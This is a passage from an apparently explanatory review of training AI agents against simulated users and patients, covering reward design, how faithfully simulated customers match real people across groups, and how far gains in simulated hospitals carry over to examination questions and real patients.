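Another solution is to score each turn. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a doctor agent that trained on 100,000 simulated dialogues of up to ten turns, in which a second copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model played the patient. A separate reward model scored each turn on five criteria. These scores can show more precisely which reply helped, but the reward model has to recognise a useful question before its effect on the rest of the dialogue is known.

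Liévin and colleagues trained their agent on much longer episodes, with up to 60 messages and eight uses of a documentation tool. They generated 57,000 cases, some with patients who resist advice or withhold information. On new simulated cases with such patients, the share of diagnoses that scored at least 4 out of 5 rose from 81% to 88%. They have not yet tested the trained agent on real patients.

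### Choosing the next practice cases

If all four consultations with Wendi had succeeded, or all four had failed, every score would have equalled the average and every advantage would have been zero. Only the penalty for drifting would then have contributed to the update. A case is useful only while the learner sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at it, so the useful cases change as the learner improves.

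GenEnv, a system from Princeton and three other American universities, trains the simulator to keep up. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, start with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One writes tasks, each with a way to check the answer, and the other attempts them. The learner trains with GRPO. If it solves a fraction $\hat{p}$ of a batch of similar tasks, the task writer earns

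$$R_{\text{env}} = \exp\big(-\beta\,(\hat{p} - 0.5)^2\big),$$

where $\beta$ now sets how sharply the reward falls away from its peak at a success rate of 50%. The task writer then trains by fine-tuning on its own tasks, with more weight on those that earned more.

Guo and colleagues support the 50% target with a proof that, for a simple form of reinforcement learning, the strength of the training signal is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true success rate. This product is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, but only 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9.

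The proof doesn't quite apply to GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels this factor. Whenever a group contains both successes and failures, the average squared advantage is 1, whatever their ratio. Difficulty then matters mainly because it affects the chance of getting a mixed group, $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. With four attempts, this chance is 88% at a success rate of 0.5 and 34% at 0.9. With 64 attempts, the number DeepSeek used, it is above 99% in both cases. Aiming precisely at 50% is therefore most valuable when groups are small.

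In training, the learner's success rate on the generated tasks rose from 13.8% and then mostly stayed between 40% and 60%. Its average score on five outside tests rose from 33.0 to 53.6. The largest gain was on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, where its score rose from 14.2 to 54.5. On TravelPlanner, which tests trip planning, it rose only from 14.3 to 16.6. The researchers scored each ALFWorld step separately, so 54.5 is not the percentage of tasks the learner could finish. A learner with a 54.5% chance of getting each step right would finish only about one in 430 ten-step tasks if any mistake meant failure.

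These gains include the effect of both ordinary and generated training tasks. To isolate the effect of the difficulty target, Guo and colleagues compared GenEnv with a version whose task writer produced new tasks but never trained. GenEnv did 12.3% better. It also scored 0.458 on a validation set, compared with 0.438 for a model trained on 3.3 times as much data, which Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. The lead is small, but it suggests that well-chosen tasks can make up for a weaker task writer.

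A task with a 50% success rate isn't necessarily worth practising. If the task writer produces an ambiguous question and picks one of two defensible answers as the key, the learner will match it about half the time. The task writer then gets its full reward, even though the learner learns nothing from the question. We can't tell from the success rate alone whether GenEnv's tasks were better than this, but its improvement on outside tests suggests that many were.

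The problem is worse in conversations about feelings, where the simulated person determines both how the conversation goes and whether it succeeds. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* that if such a simulator adapts, it may become too easily pleased or arbitrarily hostile. The learner's scores would then change for reasons unrelated to its skill. They therefore freeze the simulator and the judge, and change only which simulated users the learner meets.

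They wrote 500 scenarios, each with a person, a problem and a hidden need. The software combines a scenario with one of 24 states, made up of three levels of openness, two of emotional intensity and four of trust. The learner then has several conversations with the same person in the same state, so that differences in score reflect its replies and not the user's temperament. The inner loop is GRPO, with the user's final mood as the reward. The outer loop counts the share $\hat{p}$ of conversations in which the mood passed a threshold, and gives that state the priority

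$$B = 1 - 2\,\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

The priority is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.5 at 75%, and 0 if the learner always passes or always fails. States the learner has rarely encountered get a bonus. The software also reserves some practice for every state, so that a few unlucky early results can't permanently exclude one.

On 100 new scenarios from SAGE, a test that also measures the simulated user's final mood, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.87. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 72.01, and the dual-loop method raised it to 79.24 with the same number of practice conversations. Each method had three training runs, and the worst dual-loop run beat the best ordinary one. A learner that practised with all 24 states equally often scored 69.42, less than a learner that practised with none of them, so the benefit came from choosing the states rather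 than from their variety.

In one SAGE conversation, an illustrator complains that her partner belittles her work. The learner with ordinary training joined in her hostility, and her mood score fell from 40 to 10. The dual-loop learner talked about the recognition she was missing, and her mood score rose to 98.

SAGE measures almost the same thing that the training rewarded, so other tests are more informative. Three human raters who read conversations from 100 held-out scenarios gave the dual-loop learner 3.5 out of 4 and the ordinary one 3.0. On ESC-Eval, which uses a different simulator and judge, the lead was only 2.55 to 2.49 on a similar scale. The dual-loop learner also scored higher overall on EIBench, a test of emotional intelligence, but lower in the category "Defense".

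### Keeping lessons in weights or in notes

A designer who has a working simulator can use the same episodes to train the weights or to fill an experience memory.

Training the weights costs more at the start than using memory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs far more attempts per prompt than older methods, because it scores each attempt only against the others. In a simulation, every extra attempt requires another full conversation, with replies from the patient as well as the doctor. Memory avoids this expense but adds a running cost, since each later decision needs a search and a longer prompt. If a training run costs $50,000 and retrieved notes add one cent to each consultation, training becomes cheaper after five million consultations. Memory also works with models that their owners don't let others train.

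Notes are much easier to inspect than weights. Anyone with medical knowledge could read Agent Hospital's rule about chronic bronchitis and see that it was wrong. If training had put the same habit into the weights, a reviewer would have had to think of testing the model on patients with short, dry coughs to find it.

A faulty rule in an agent's notes is also easier to remove than a bad change to its weights, though deleting the rule may not be enough. MedAgent-Zero, Agent Hospital's learning method, stores the reasoning behind each correct answer, and the agent may have written some of that reasoning with the faulty rule in its prompt. Those stored cases could preserve the mistake after the rule is deleted. The most reliable way to undo a bad change to weights is to restore a copy from before the bad episodes and repeat all the later training without them. In a system like AMIE, this could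 also require new simulated patients, because the affected model would have written and played the patients in every later round.

Forgetting is a greater risk for weights, because every task uses the same ones and training on one task can damage performance on another. As a precaution, AMIE's training mixture kept the real dialogues and examination questions in every round, and GenEnv's learner keeps practising on its earlier episodes. The drift penalty in GRPO also helps.

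It is less clear how much such precautions help. When Wei and colleagues removed the practice reserved for every state, the SAGE score fell from 78.11 to 77.03. They tested this removal only once, and some of their repeated runs of the same method differed by more than that.

New notes don't overwrite old ones, but the prompt has limited room, so a useful note can drop out of use as the memory grows. Notes can also be combined with weight training. Liévin and colleagues describe *Doctor-R1* as retrieving past episodes while it trains the weights. A more cautious combination would store new lessons as notes and train on them only after people had checked them.

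## How closely simulated people match real ones

A simulated customer or patient supplies one side of a conversation and often also rates how the conversation went, so its fidelity has two parts. *Behavioural fidelity* means that simulated customers ask, answer, complain and give up about as often as real customers do in the same situation. *Evaluative fidelity* means that they rate the learner as real customers would.

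A simulated person can talk realistically but judge the learner unrealistically, or the reverse. If a simulated customer makes realistic complaints but always gives five stars, the learner gets full marks even if it ignores the complaints. In the empathy training by Wei and colleagues, the reward was the simulated user's final mood, so errors in either the user's replies or its mood could affect what the learner learned.

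To be faithful, a simulator has to match how often real people react in each way. It doesn't have to predict what one particular person will write next, since two real customers with the same problem will write different things. To measure the match, researchers need many people to do the same tasks as the simulator.

### Replacing the simulated customer with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers on τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. In each task, the customer's instructions describe a request about a flight or a shop order, and the agent has to look up and change database entries while following company rules. The researchers had 451 people in the United States play the customers, in three groups that each covered all 165 tasks, and then had 31 language models play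 the same customers. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 throughout.

The researchers summarised the results in an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four scores compare behaviour: communication style, how much information customers give at once, how they express doubt and ask for clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. The other two compare how often the agent succeeded and how customers rated it. The researchers also compared the groups of people with one another and got an index of 92.7, which is roughly what a perfect simulator would score. The best language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

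In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the same customer and gave the same facts in a full sentence, adding that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages contained a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 49% of GPT-4o's.

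The simulated customers were also more forgiving. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, the human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised for not knowing the right booking number and suggested another change the agent could make in the meantime. An agent that practises with such customers learns little about getting missing facts from a terse, annoyed person.

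The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated people, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. A company that relied on that simulator would overestimate its agent's success rate by about 14 percentage points.

Using a more capable model didn't reliably help. OpenAI's models improved from 62.1 on the index for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and its much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 61.7, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, less than the smaller and older Claude 3 Haiku. A likely reason, suggested in *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), is that companies train these models to be excellent assistants, so they write clear, cooperative messages even when playing the person who needs help.

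To test separately whether a model's ratings match people's, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations that people had rated. Its ratings of how human-like the agent seemed were 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-option scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did. A learner rewarded with such ratings would get credit for a manner that real customers find robotic.

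Replacing the ratings with a fixed rule doesn't solve the problem. The test's own rule checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Customers can't see the database, so they may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order. But an agent can also fail the check after solving the customer's problem in a way the test's designers hadn't expected, and other researchers have found mistakes in some of the tasks.

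### What the overlap score measures

For each kind of behaviour, the index uses a measure of overlap called the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If $H$ is how often people do something and $M$ is how often the simulator does it, the score is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

Suppose people voice frustration in 20% of their messages and the simulator does so in 5%. The score is $2 \times 5 / (5 + 20) \times 100 = 40$. It would be 100 if the two rates were equal, and 0 if the simulator never voiced frustration.

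The score depends heavily on which behaviour the researchers count. If they counted calm messages instead, the rates for the same conversations would be 80% for people and 95% for the simulator, and the score would be 91. Rare behaviours also count as much as common ones. Rates of 2% and 0.5% would also give a score of 40, even though the simulator would differ from people in only about one message in 67. An index of 76.0 therefore doesn't mean that a simulator is 76% human. Comparing it with the 92.7 for people is more informative, because both numbers come from the same measures.

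The overlap score also compares only averages. Suppose one real customer in five is furious from start to finish and the others stay calm, while every simulated customer is annoyed in a fifth of their messages. The simulator would score 100, but an agent trained with it would never meet a furious customer.

### Which people the simulator resembles

Real customers also differ by age, dialect and country. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated customers match some groups better than others. They used the retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout.

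The researchers first varied the model that played the customer. Switching it from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9% of the tasks. The researchers couldn't rule out that part of this increase arose because the tasks were in the newer model's training data.

For the comparison with people, they chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the agent had failed in all five attempts with a simulated customer, and at the easiest it had succeeded in all five. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four tasks. If $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level, the calibration error is

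$$\sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|,$$

which is the average gap between the two success rates, whichever is higher.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of its conversations with American participants, compared with 50.0% with simulated customers on the same tasks. The averages are close because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. At the hardest level, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. Where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with the Americans.

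Some of the gap at the hardest level is probably chance. A task that the agent can solve one time in five has a 33% probability of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks would have gone better in a second set of simulated attempts. But chance in the simulated results doesn't easily explain why the match was worse for some groups than others, since the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the results were:

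| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |

The simulated customers matched Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) worst. Across all ages, the calibration error was 20.3 points for AAVE speakers and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English (SAE). The agent also succeeded less often with AAVE speakers. Among Americans aged 55 and over, its success rate was 33.4% with AAVE speakers and 52.1% with SAE speakers, although the AAVE group had only 22 people. The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

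Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to find out who had made the mistake. With people, the customer alone was responsible in 62% of the failures and the agent alone in about 24%. With simulated customers, the figures were 40% and 49%. An agent trained in simulation would therefore get too little practice at noticing and correcting customers' mistakes.

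However, the human participants in both studies were also playing a part. They read from written instructions about orders they had never placed, so they could make a "customer error" by misreading a line. Real customers know what they bought and have their own money at stake, so they may make fewer such mistakes and lose their temper more often.

Simulated users can be misleading in medicine as well. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave about 1,300 British people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. When a language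 model played the person asking for advice, the figure was about 60%, lower than for the models alone but still far higher than for real people.

### How small errors add up

A simulator that is almost right at every turn could still be badly wrong about how conversations end. The *total variation* distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose that, whatever has been said so far, the distance between the distributions of simulated and real replies is at most $e = 0.02$. Then no kind of reply is more than two percentage points too common or too rare.

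It is possible to pair each simulated conversation with a real one so that, as long as the two have been identical up to that point, the next replies are also identical with probability at least $1-e$. After $H$ turns, the two conversations are still the same with probability at least $(1-e)^H$, and identical conversations have the same outcome. The probabilities of success can therefore differ by at most

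$$\left|p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}}\right| \le 1-(1-e)^H \le He.$$

Over 20 turns, the simpler limit on the right is $20 \times 0.02 = 0.40$, and the more exact one is 0.33. By the simpler limit, an agent that succeeds with 80% of simulated customers might succeed with as few as 40% of real ones.

This is a worst case because it assumes that whenever a simulated conversation differs at all from the real one, the agent succeeds in simulation and fails in reality. Most differences are much less harmful. If a real customer leaves out an order number that a simulated one would have given, the agent can ask for it. Some differences will also make the real conversation easier, which offsets part of the damage.

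A per-turn gap of 0.02 is optimistic. GPT-4o's rate of very short messages alone differed from people's by 28 percentage points. If a gap of that size occurred at every turn, $He$ would exceed 1 after four turns and the limit would no longer rule anything out. In practice, the simulation overstated success by at most 14 points, presumably because much of the gap was in style rather than substance. The formula gives a reason to take small errors seriously, but measuring the harm they do requires a comparison with people.

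For training, the improvement in success rate matters most. If the simulated success rate can be wrong by up to 0.40 both before and after training, a simulated gain of 0.50 doesn't guarantee a real gain. In practice, much of the error will often be the same both times and cancel out. For example, a simulator that adds 0.10 to every agent's success rate still measures improvement correctly. Errors that grow as the learner adapts to the simulator are dangerous because they don't cancel out.

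Letting the learner change only a little at a time can limit such errors. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a system in which a language model imitates websites and other software, and gives a lower limit on how much a learner trained in DreamGym improves in the real environment. The proof relies on trust-region assumptions, which keep each new version of the learner close to the previous one. A learner that has barely changed runs into mostly the same situations as before, and so mostly the same simulator errors. Small changes can still add up to a large one over a long training run.

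The DreamGym researchers also argue that practice doesn't have to be perfectly realistic, as long as it is varied and informative and actions have the right consequences. That is a reasonable standard for a simulated website, where clicking "Buy" should lead to a payment page. With a simulated person, the consequences are hard to get right because they depend on how someone would respond to what the learner says.

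### Asking for more difficult customers

The easiest remedy is to change the simulator's prompt. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt instructing GPT-5-mini to play customers who reveal facts gradually, vary their tone, push back and get frustrated after errors. In a trial on 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and expressions of emotion became rarer instead of more common. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

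When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customers to be less polite, the match improved for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but worsened for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. They also gave the simulated customer a typical name and home city from each country, which lowered the calibration error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. A prompt can change a simulator's behaviour, but without data from real people a designer can't tell whether the change is an improvement.

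### Training simulated users to resist

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, train the simulated user to be a tougher opponent. Their main example is persuading someone to donate to charity. A model estimates the user's beliefs, wishes and intentions after each exchange, along with how receptive, how confident and how positive the user is. The software then calculates how far the user has moved towards donating. If $\Delta s$ is the movement in one exchange, the simulated user's reward is

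$$r = -w_1\,\Delta s + w_2\,q,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights and $q$ is 1 if a judge considers the reply rational and −1 if it doesn't. The first term rewards the user for resisting, and the second is there to stop the user from refusing everything. The persuader and the user take turns training, so each has to cope with an improved version of the other.

The trained persuader succeeded in 78.8% of 99 conversations with the harder of two simulated users, compared with 57.6% for a persuader that had only learned to imitate human dialogues. When the researchers counted only successes in which the user had behaved rationally, the lead shrank to 56.6% against 45.5%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Most of the gain in overall success depended on combining training against a resisting user with a hand-designed scheme for when to build rapport and when to ask for the money.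 A persuader with only the training succeeded in 62.6% of conversations, and one with only the scheme succeeded in 61.6%.

The results are harder to interpret for the other three tasks: emotional support, empathy and price negotiation. In those training runs, the weight on rationality was zero, so the scored reward came entirely from resisting. A separate penalty kept the simulated users from drifting too far from the human dialogues they first learned from. In the negotiation task, the seller trained to resist was easier for the buyer than the seller that had only imitated people.

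People who checked parts of this system agreed with the judge about whether a reply was rational in 91.8% of 425 cases. But no real person talked to the trained persuader, and Liu and colleagues state that these checks don't establish how it would perform with real users. A simulated user can also be too difficult. In some failed conversations, the persuader kept asking for a donation after the user had said they couldn't afford one, and a real person might well have ended the conversation there.

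### Learning from what real users wrote

Another approach is to train a simulator on messages from real users. *Flipping the Dialogue* does this with UserLM-8b and reports that, compared with an assistant model prompted to play the user, it gives a more realistic estimate of how well an assistant handles coding and mathematics conversations.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether such simulators also produce better assistants. They trained the same small assistant several times with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. The simplest simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to act as a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what people wrote in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Then 283 people used the resulting assistants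 and chose between them in pairs.

In tests with real people, the assistant trained with the prompted user beat the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is about chance, even though its rewards from that simulated user had risen. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did moderately better, beating the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time (±3.8 points) and the assistant trained with the prompted user 57.3% of the time.

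On WildBench, an automated test built from real conversations, the same two assistants beat the untrained one 55.4% and 68.4% of the time. Both figures are higher than those from people. The researchers had kept WildBench's conversations out of training, but these come from the same collection as the fine-tuned simulator's data, which may have favoured the assistant trained with that simulator.

Better prompts for the simulated users helped to a limited extent. An assistant trained with simulated users that started with a real person's opening message won 59.9% of the WildBench comparisons with the untrained assistant, and one trained with users assigned traits such as impatience won 61.3%. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%, while enlarging the prompted simulators brought no clear gain. Realistic users made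 the most difference in creative writing and no detectable difference in mathematics or coding, where an answer is usually right or wrong regardless of the user.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour scored only 46.9 to 67.2 on the index. One of them, UserLM-8b, scored 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The service agent succeeded less often with these four models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following detailed role instructions rather than to greater realism.

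The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Suh and colleagues trained their simulator on open-ended chats and tested the assistants on similar ones, whereas a τ-bench customer must keep to a particular order, budget and set of preferences. For customer service or medicine, designers would probably need recordings of real customers or patients, and a separate group of people to test the result.

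## Medical skill: gains in simulation against evidence from real patients

Practice on simulated patients helps real ones only if the improvement carries over. We can write transfer, the part of a simulated gain that remains outside the simulator, as a fraction:

$$T = \frac{\text{outside score after practice} - \text{outside score before practice}}{\text{simulated score after practice} - \text{simulated score before practice}}.$$

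If practice raises a doctor agent's accuracy from 60% to 90% on simulated patients and from 60% to 70% on real ones, $T$ is one third. Calculating $T$ requires all four scores, but medical studies often lack the score from outside the simulation before practice. Without that score, it is hard to tell whether an agent that correctly diagnoses 90% of real patients improved through practice or would have done as well without it.

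Tests also differ in how independent they are of the simulator. New patients from the same simulator can show whether an agent has learned more than individual cases, but any mistakes in how the simulator generates patients affect them too. Examination questions come from human authors, though they give the agent all the findings at once. Trained actors hold a real conversation but work from a script. Hospital records contain real illnesses and test results, but not the answers to questions nobody asked at the time. Studies with live patients combine real illness with real conversation, but they are slow and expensive and need close supervision.

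### New patients from the same simulator

The revised version of Agent Hospital has 21 clinical departments that together treat 339 diseases. In each department, the doctor agent practised on 20,000 simulated patients, and Li and colleagues then tested it on 200 new ones. Across all departments, its diagnostic accuracy rose from 76.98% before practice to 95.31% afterwards, and its accuracy in choosing medical tests rose from 66.14% to 98.76%.

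Some individual gains were very large. Diagnostic accuracy for rheumatic heart disease rose from 9% to 82%, and accuracy in choosing psychiatric tests rose from 23.5% to 99.5%. The psychiatry gain probably reflects the simulator's conventions more than medical skill. Psychiatrists diagnose mainly by interview, so when an agent has to pick a test, the "right" one depends partly on which tests the reference text mentions.

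The new patients came from the same model and reference text as the practice patients. With 20,000 practice patients and about 16 diseases per department, the agent had seen an average of more than 1,200 patients with each disease before the test. Almost any new patient would closely resemble several practice patients, which makes it easy for software that looks up similar cases to find the right answer.

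Two other simulators gave their doctor agents far fewer examples of each disease, and the gains were smaller. *OpenHospital* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated hospital with 38 doctor agents in 19 departments, all run by a Qwen3 model from Alibaba. Its 12,000 synthetic patients cover 583 diseases and 467 combinations of two diseases, so there are about ten practice patients for each. The doctor agents question the patient, order tests and, if necessary, consult a colleague from another department. After each case, they compare their decisions with the answer key and store what they learned.

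The doctor agents worked through 22 batches of about 500 patients. Between the first and last batches, their diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.11% to 57.34%, about half of Agent Hospital's gain. The score a language model gave their treatment plans rose only from 58.49% to 61.52%.

The largest improvement was in the choice of tests, from 45.05% to 61.31%. This score is the share of the ordered tests that appear on a standard list for the patient's condition. It falls when a doctor orders an unnecessary test but not when they omit an important one, so a doctor who ordered only one of five essential tests would score 100%. Part of the improvement could therefore come from ordering fewer tests rather than better ones.

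Liu and colleagues had a second language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, rate the synthetic patients' medical consistency. It gave them 4.41 out of 5, but it may share some of the first model's mistakes. The researchers didn't test the doctor agents outside the simulator.

### Repeated cases and new ones

A doctor agent can also appear to improve because it sees the same patients again. *MEDEVOEVAL* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much difference this makes, using 700 medical examination questions turned into simulated outpatient visits. The doctor agent hears a brief complaint and can then ask questions or request tests up to ten times, with at most three tests, before it must give a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A second model plays the patient and a third grades the result. Two physicians checked 50 of the conversions and found that all kept the original diagnosis.

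The doctor agent, a small Alibaba model called Qwen-Turbo, has an experience memory much like the one in Agent Hospital. After each visit, the grading model can write a short rule, such as which test to request for a certain complaint, and the software shows the doctor the three most relevant rules in later visits. Zhang ran the same 500 cases in the same order several times:

| Condition | Fully correct diagnoses |
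|---|---|
| No memory | 9.2% |
| First pass, starting with an empty memory | 13.6% |
| Second pass, keeping the memory | 27.6% |
| Third pass, keeping the memory | 34.2% |

Accuracy nearly quadrupled over three passes through the same cases, but most of the increase came after the first pass. By then, the agent's memory already held rules about those cases, written by a model that knew the answers.

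Zhang then tested the agent on 200 cases from outside the stream. It got 26.0% of the diagnoses fully right without memory and 29.5% with the memory from the third pass. This gain of 3.5 percentage points is 14% of the 25.0-point gain on the 500 repeated cases. Only the gains are comparable, because the repeated cases were evidently harder. The new cases still came from the same simulator, so the result doesn't measure transfer to anything outside it.

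A gain of 3.5 points on 200 cases is seven extra patients, which could easily be luck. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 10.5. The experiment doesn't rule out a useful improvement but was too small to establish one.

Zhang compared seven outcomes on the new cases, which raises the risk of a false positive. If memory made no difference to any of them and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would appear statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold is $1 - 0.95^7$, or about 30%. Zhang therefore used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The share of visits with a passing overall grade rose from 18.0% to 25.5%, an increase that would have been significant on its own but wasn't after correction.

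Only two differences did. The agent needed 5.7 turns per visit instead of 6.6, and its "utility" rose from 0.019 to 0.068. Utility combines the quality of the outcome with the cost of getting there:

$$U = 0.6\,S - 0.2\,\frac{T}{10} - 0.1\,\frac{E}{3} - 0.1\,R,$$

where $S$ is the overall grade from 0 to 1, $T$ the number of turns, $E$ the number of tests, and $R$ the share of requested tests that returned no result. The reduction in turns alone accounts for about 0.018 of the 0.048 increase, or nearly two fifths. Most of the rest comes from a higher average grade, and that increase was not significant on its own after correction. The firmest conclusion is that the agent learned to finish sooner without doing noticeably worse.

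The agent also kept adding to its memory during this test, so it could learn from earlier new cases before it saw later ones. In a stricter experiment on 100 cases, Zhang froze the memory and gave the agent either relevant rules or rules meant for other kinds of patients. The agent got 30% of the diagnoses right with relevant rules and 25% with irrelevant ones. After correction, the only significant difference was that the agent ordered more tests with relevant rules.

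Replacing the model made a larger difference than giving it a memory. Without memory, Qwen-Turbo got 10.0% of the diagnoses fully right on 80 cases from the stream, while GLM-5, a much stronger model, got 37.5%. A hospital wanting a better doctor agent would probably gain more from switching to GLM-5 than from running Qwen-Turbo through the same 500 cases again.

Zhang's results and those from the other two simulators fit a pattern in which agents improved more on new patients when they had more practice patients per disease. The three studies used different models, graded answers differently and required different things of the agent, so other explanations are possible. But if the pattern holds, Agent Hospital's 95.31% depends heavily on having many near-duplicate patients for each disease, and real patients are less likely to be so similar.

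### From simulated patients to examination questions

Li and colleagues also tested their doctor agents on MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. The test has 1,273 questions, each with a short description of a patient and a list of possible answers. They compared their agent with the plain model and with Medprompt, a method that shows the model similar questions with worked answers and combines several attempts. The percentages of correct answers were:

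| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 58.29 | 78.16 | 88.22 | 95.05 |
| Medprompt | 73.76 | 89.47 | 91.52 | 95.36 |
| Agent Hospital's doctor agent | 74.31 | 89.71 | 92.22 | 96.15 |
| The same agent with real practice questions added | 76.83 | 91.20 | 92.77 | 96.15 |

With GPT-3.5, the doctor agent gained 16.0 points over the plain model, nearly 90% of its gain on simulated patients. That percentage does not measure how much of the skill transferred, because Medprompt gained 15.5 points without simulated patients. Most of the improvement was therefore available to any method that retrieves worked examples and lets the model do more reasoning.

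The doctor agent's lead over Medprompt is small with every model. With GPT-4o, it answered 1,174 questions correctly and Medprompt answered 1,165. The nine-question difference could be due to chance, so it is fairer to say that the doctor agent matched Medprompt, and it did so without using any of MedQA's own practice questions. Generating training material could be an advantage in fields that have no such collection of questions with known answers.

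It is harder to tell how much of that material has to come from simulated patients. Agent Hospital's doctors also store their correct answers to questions based on medical documents. The revised version also uses such questions to test the rules the doctors write after a mistake. This is stricter than the original test, but it means the documents now affect both parts of the memory.

Some examination topics involve no patients. Li and colleagues' simulated hospital has 11 non-clinical departments, including pharmacology, biochemistry and anatomy, whose agents can learn only by reading. Any improvement on questions in these subjects must come from the documents they read or from how the software prompts the model.

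Some evidence suggests that treating simulated patients also helped. In the respiratory department, the agent's accuracy on examination questions about lung disease generally rose as it treated more of them, a result that Li and colleagues call preliminary. They also found that removing either the stored cases or the stored rules lowered the MedQA score, and that the rules seemed to matter more. The agent writes these rules after making mistakes with patients, which suggests that practice contributed to the score. A cleaner experiment would compare two agents that had read the same documents, where only one agent had also treated patients.

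The researchers also used the test to decide which departments the hospital needed, by having GPT-4 sort all of MedQA's test questions by specialty. This doesn't reveal any answers, but it means that the hospital covers exactly the topics on the test, whereas doctors have no such list in advance for real patients.

The gain over the plain model shrinks as the model improves, from 16.0 points with GPT-3.5 to 1.1 with o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. This is partly because a model that already scores 95% has little room to improve, but the doctor agent also removed a smaller share of the mistakes, 22% of o1-preview's compared with 53% of GPT-4's. Adding real practice questions made no difference to o1-preview's score. Repeating the experiment with a current model would reveal little, because a test on which the plain model misses only a few dozen questions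 can't measure much improvement.

Even a large gain on MedQA would be weak evidence that a doctor agent had become better at treating real patients. One MedQA question asks for a treatment for an overactive thyroid. The doctor agent picked methimazole, which reduces thyroid hormone production, over propranolol, which only relieves the symptoms. Choosing correctly takes medical knowledge, but the question already provides the relevant findings, omits most of the irrelevant ones and limits the choice to a few options. With a real patient, collecting and sorting the findings and narrowing the options is much of a doctor's work.

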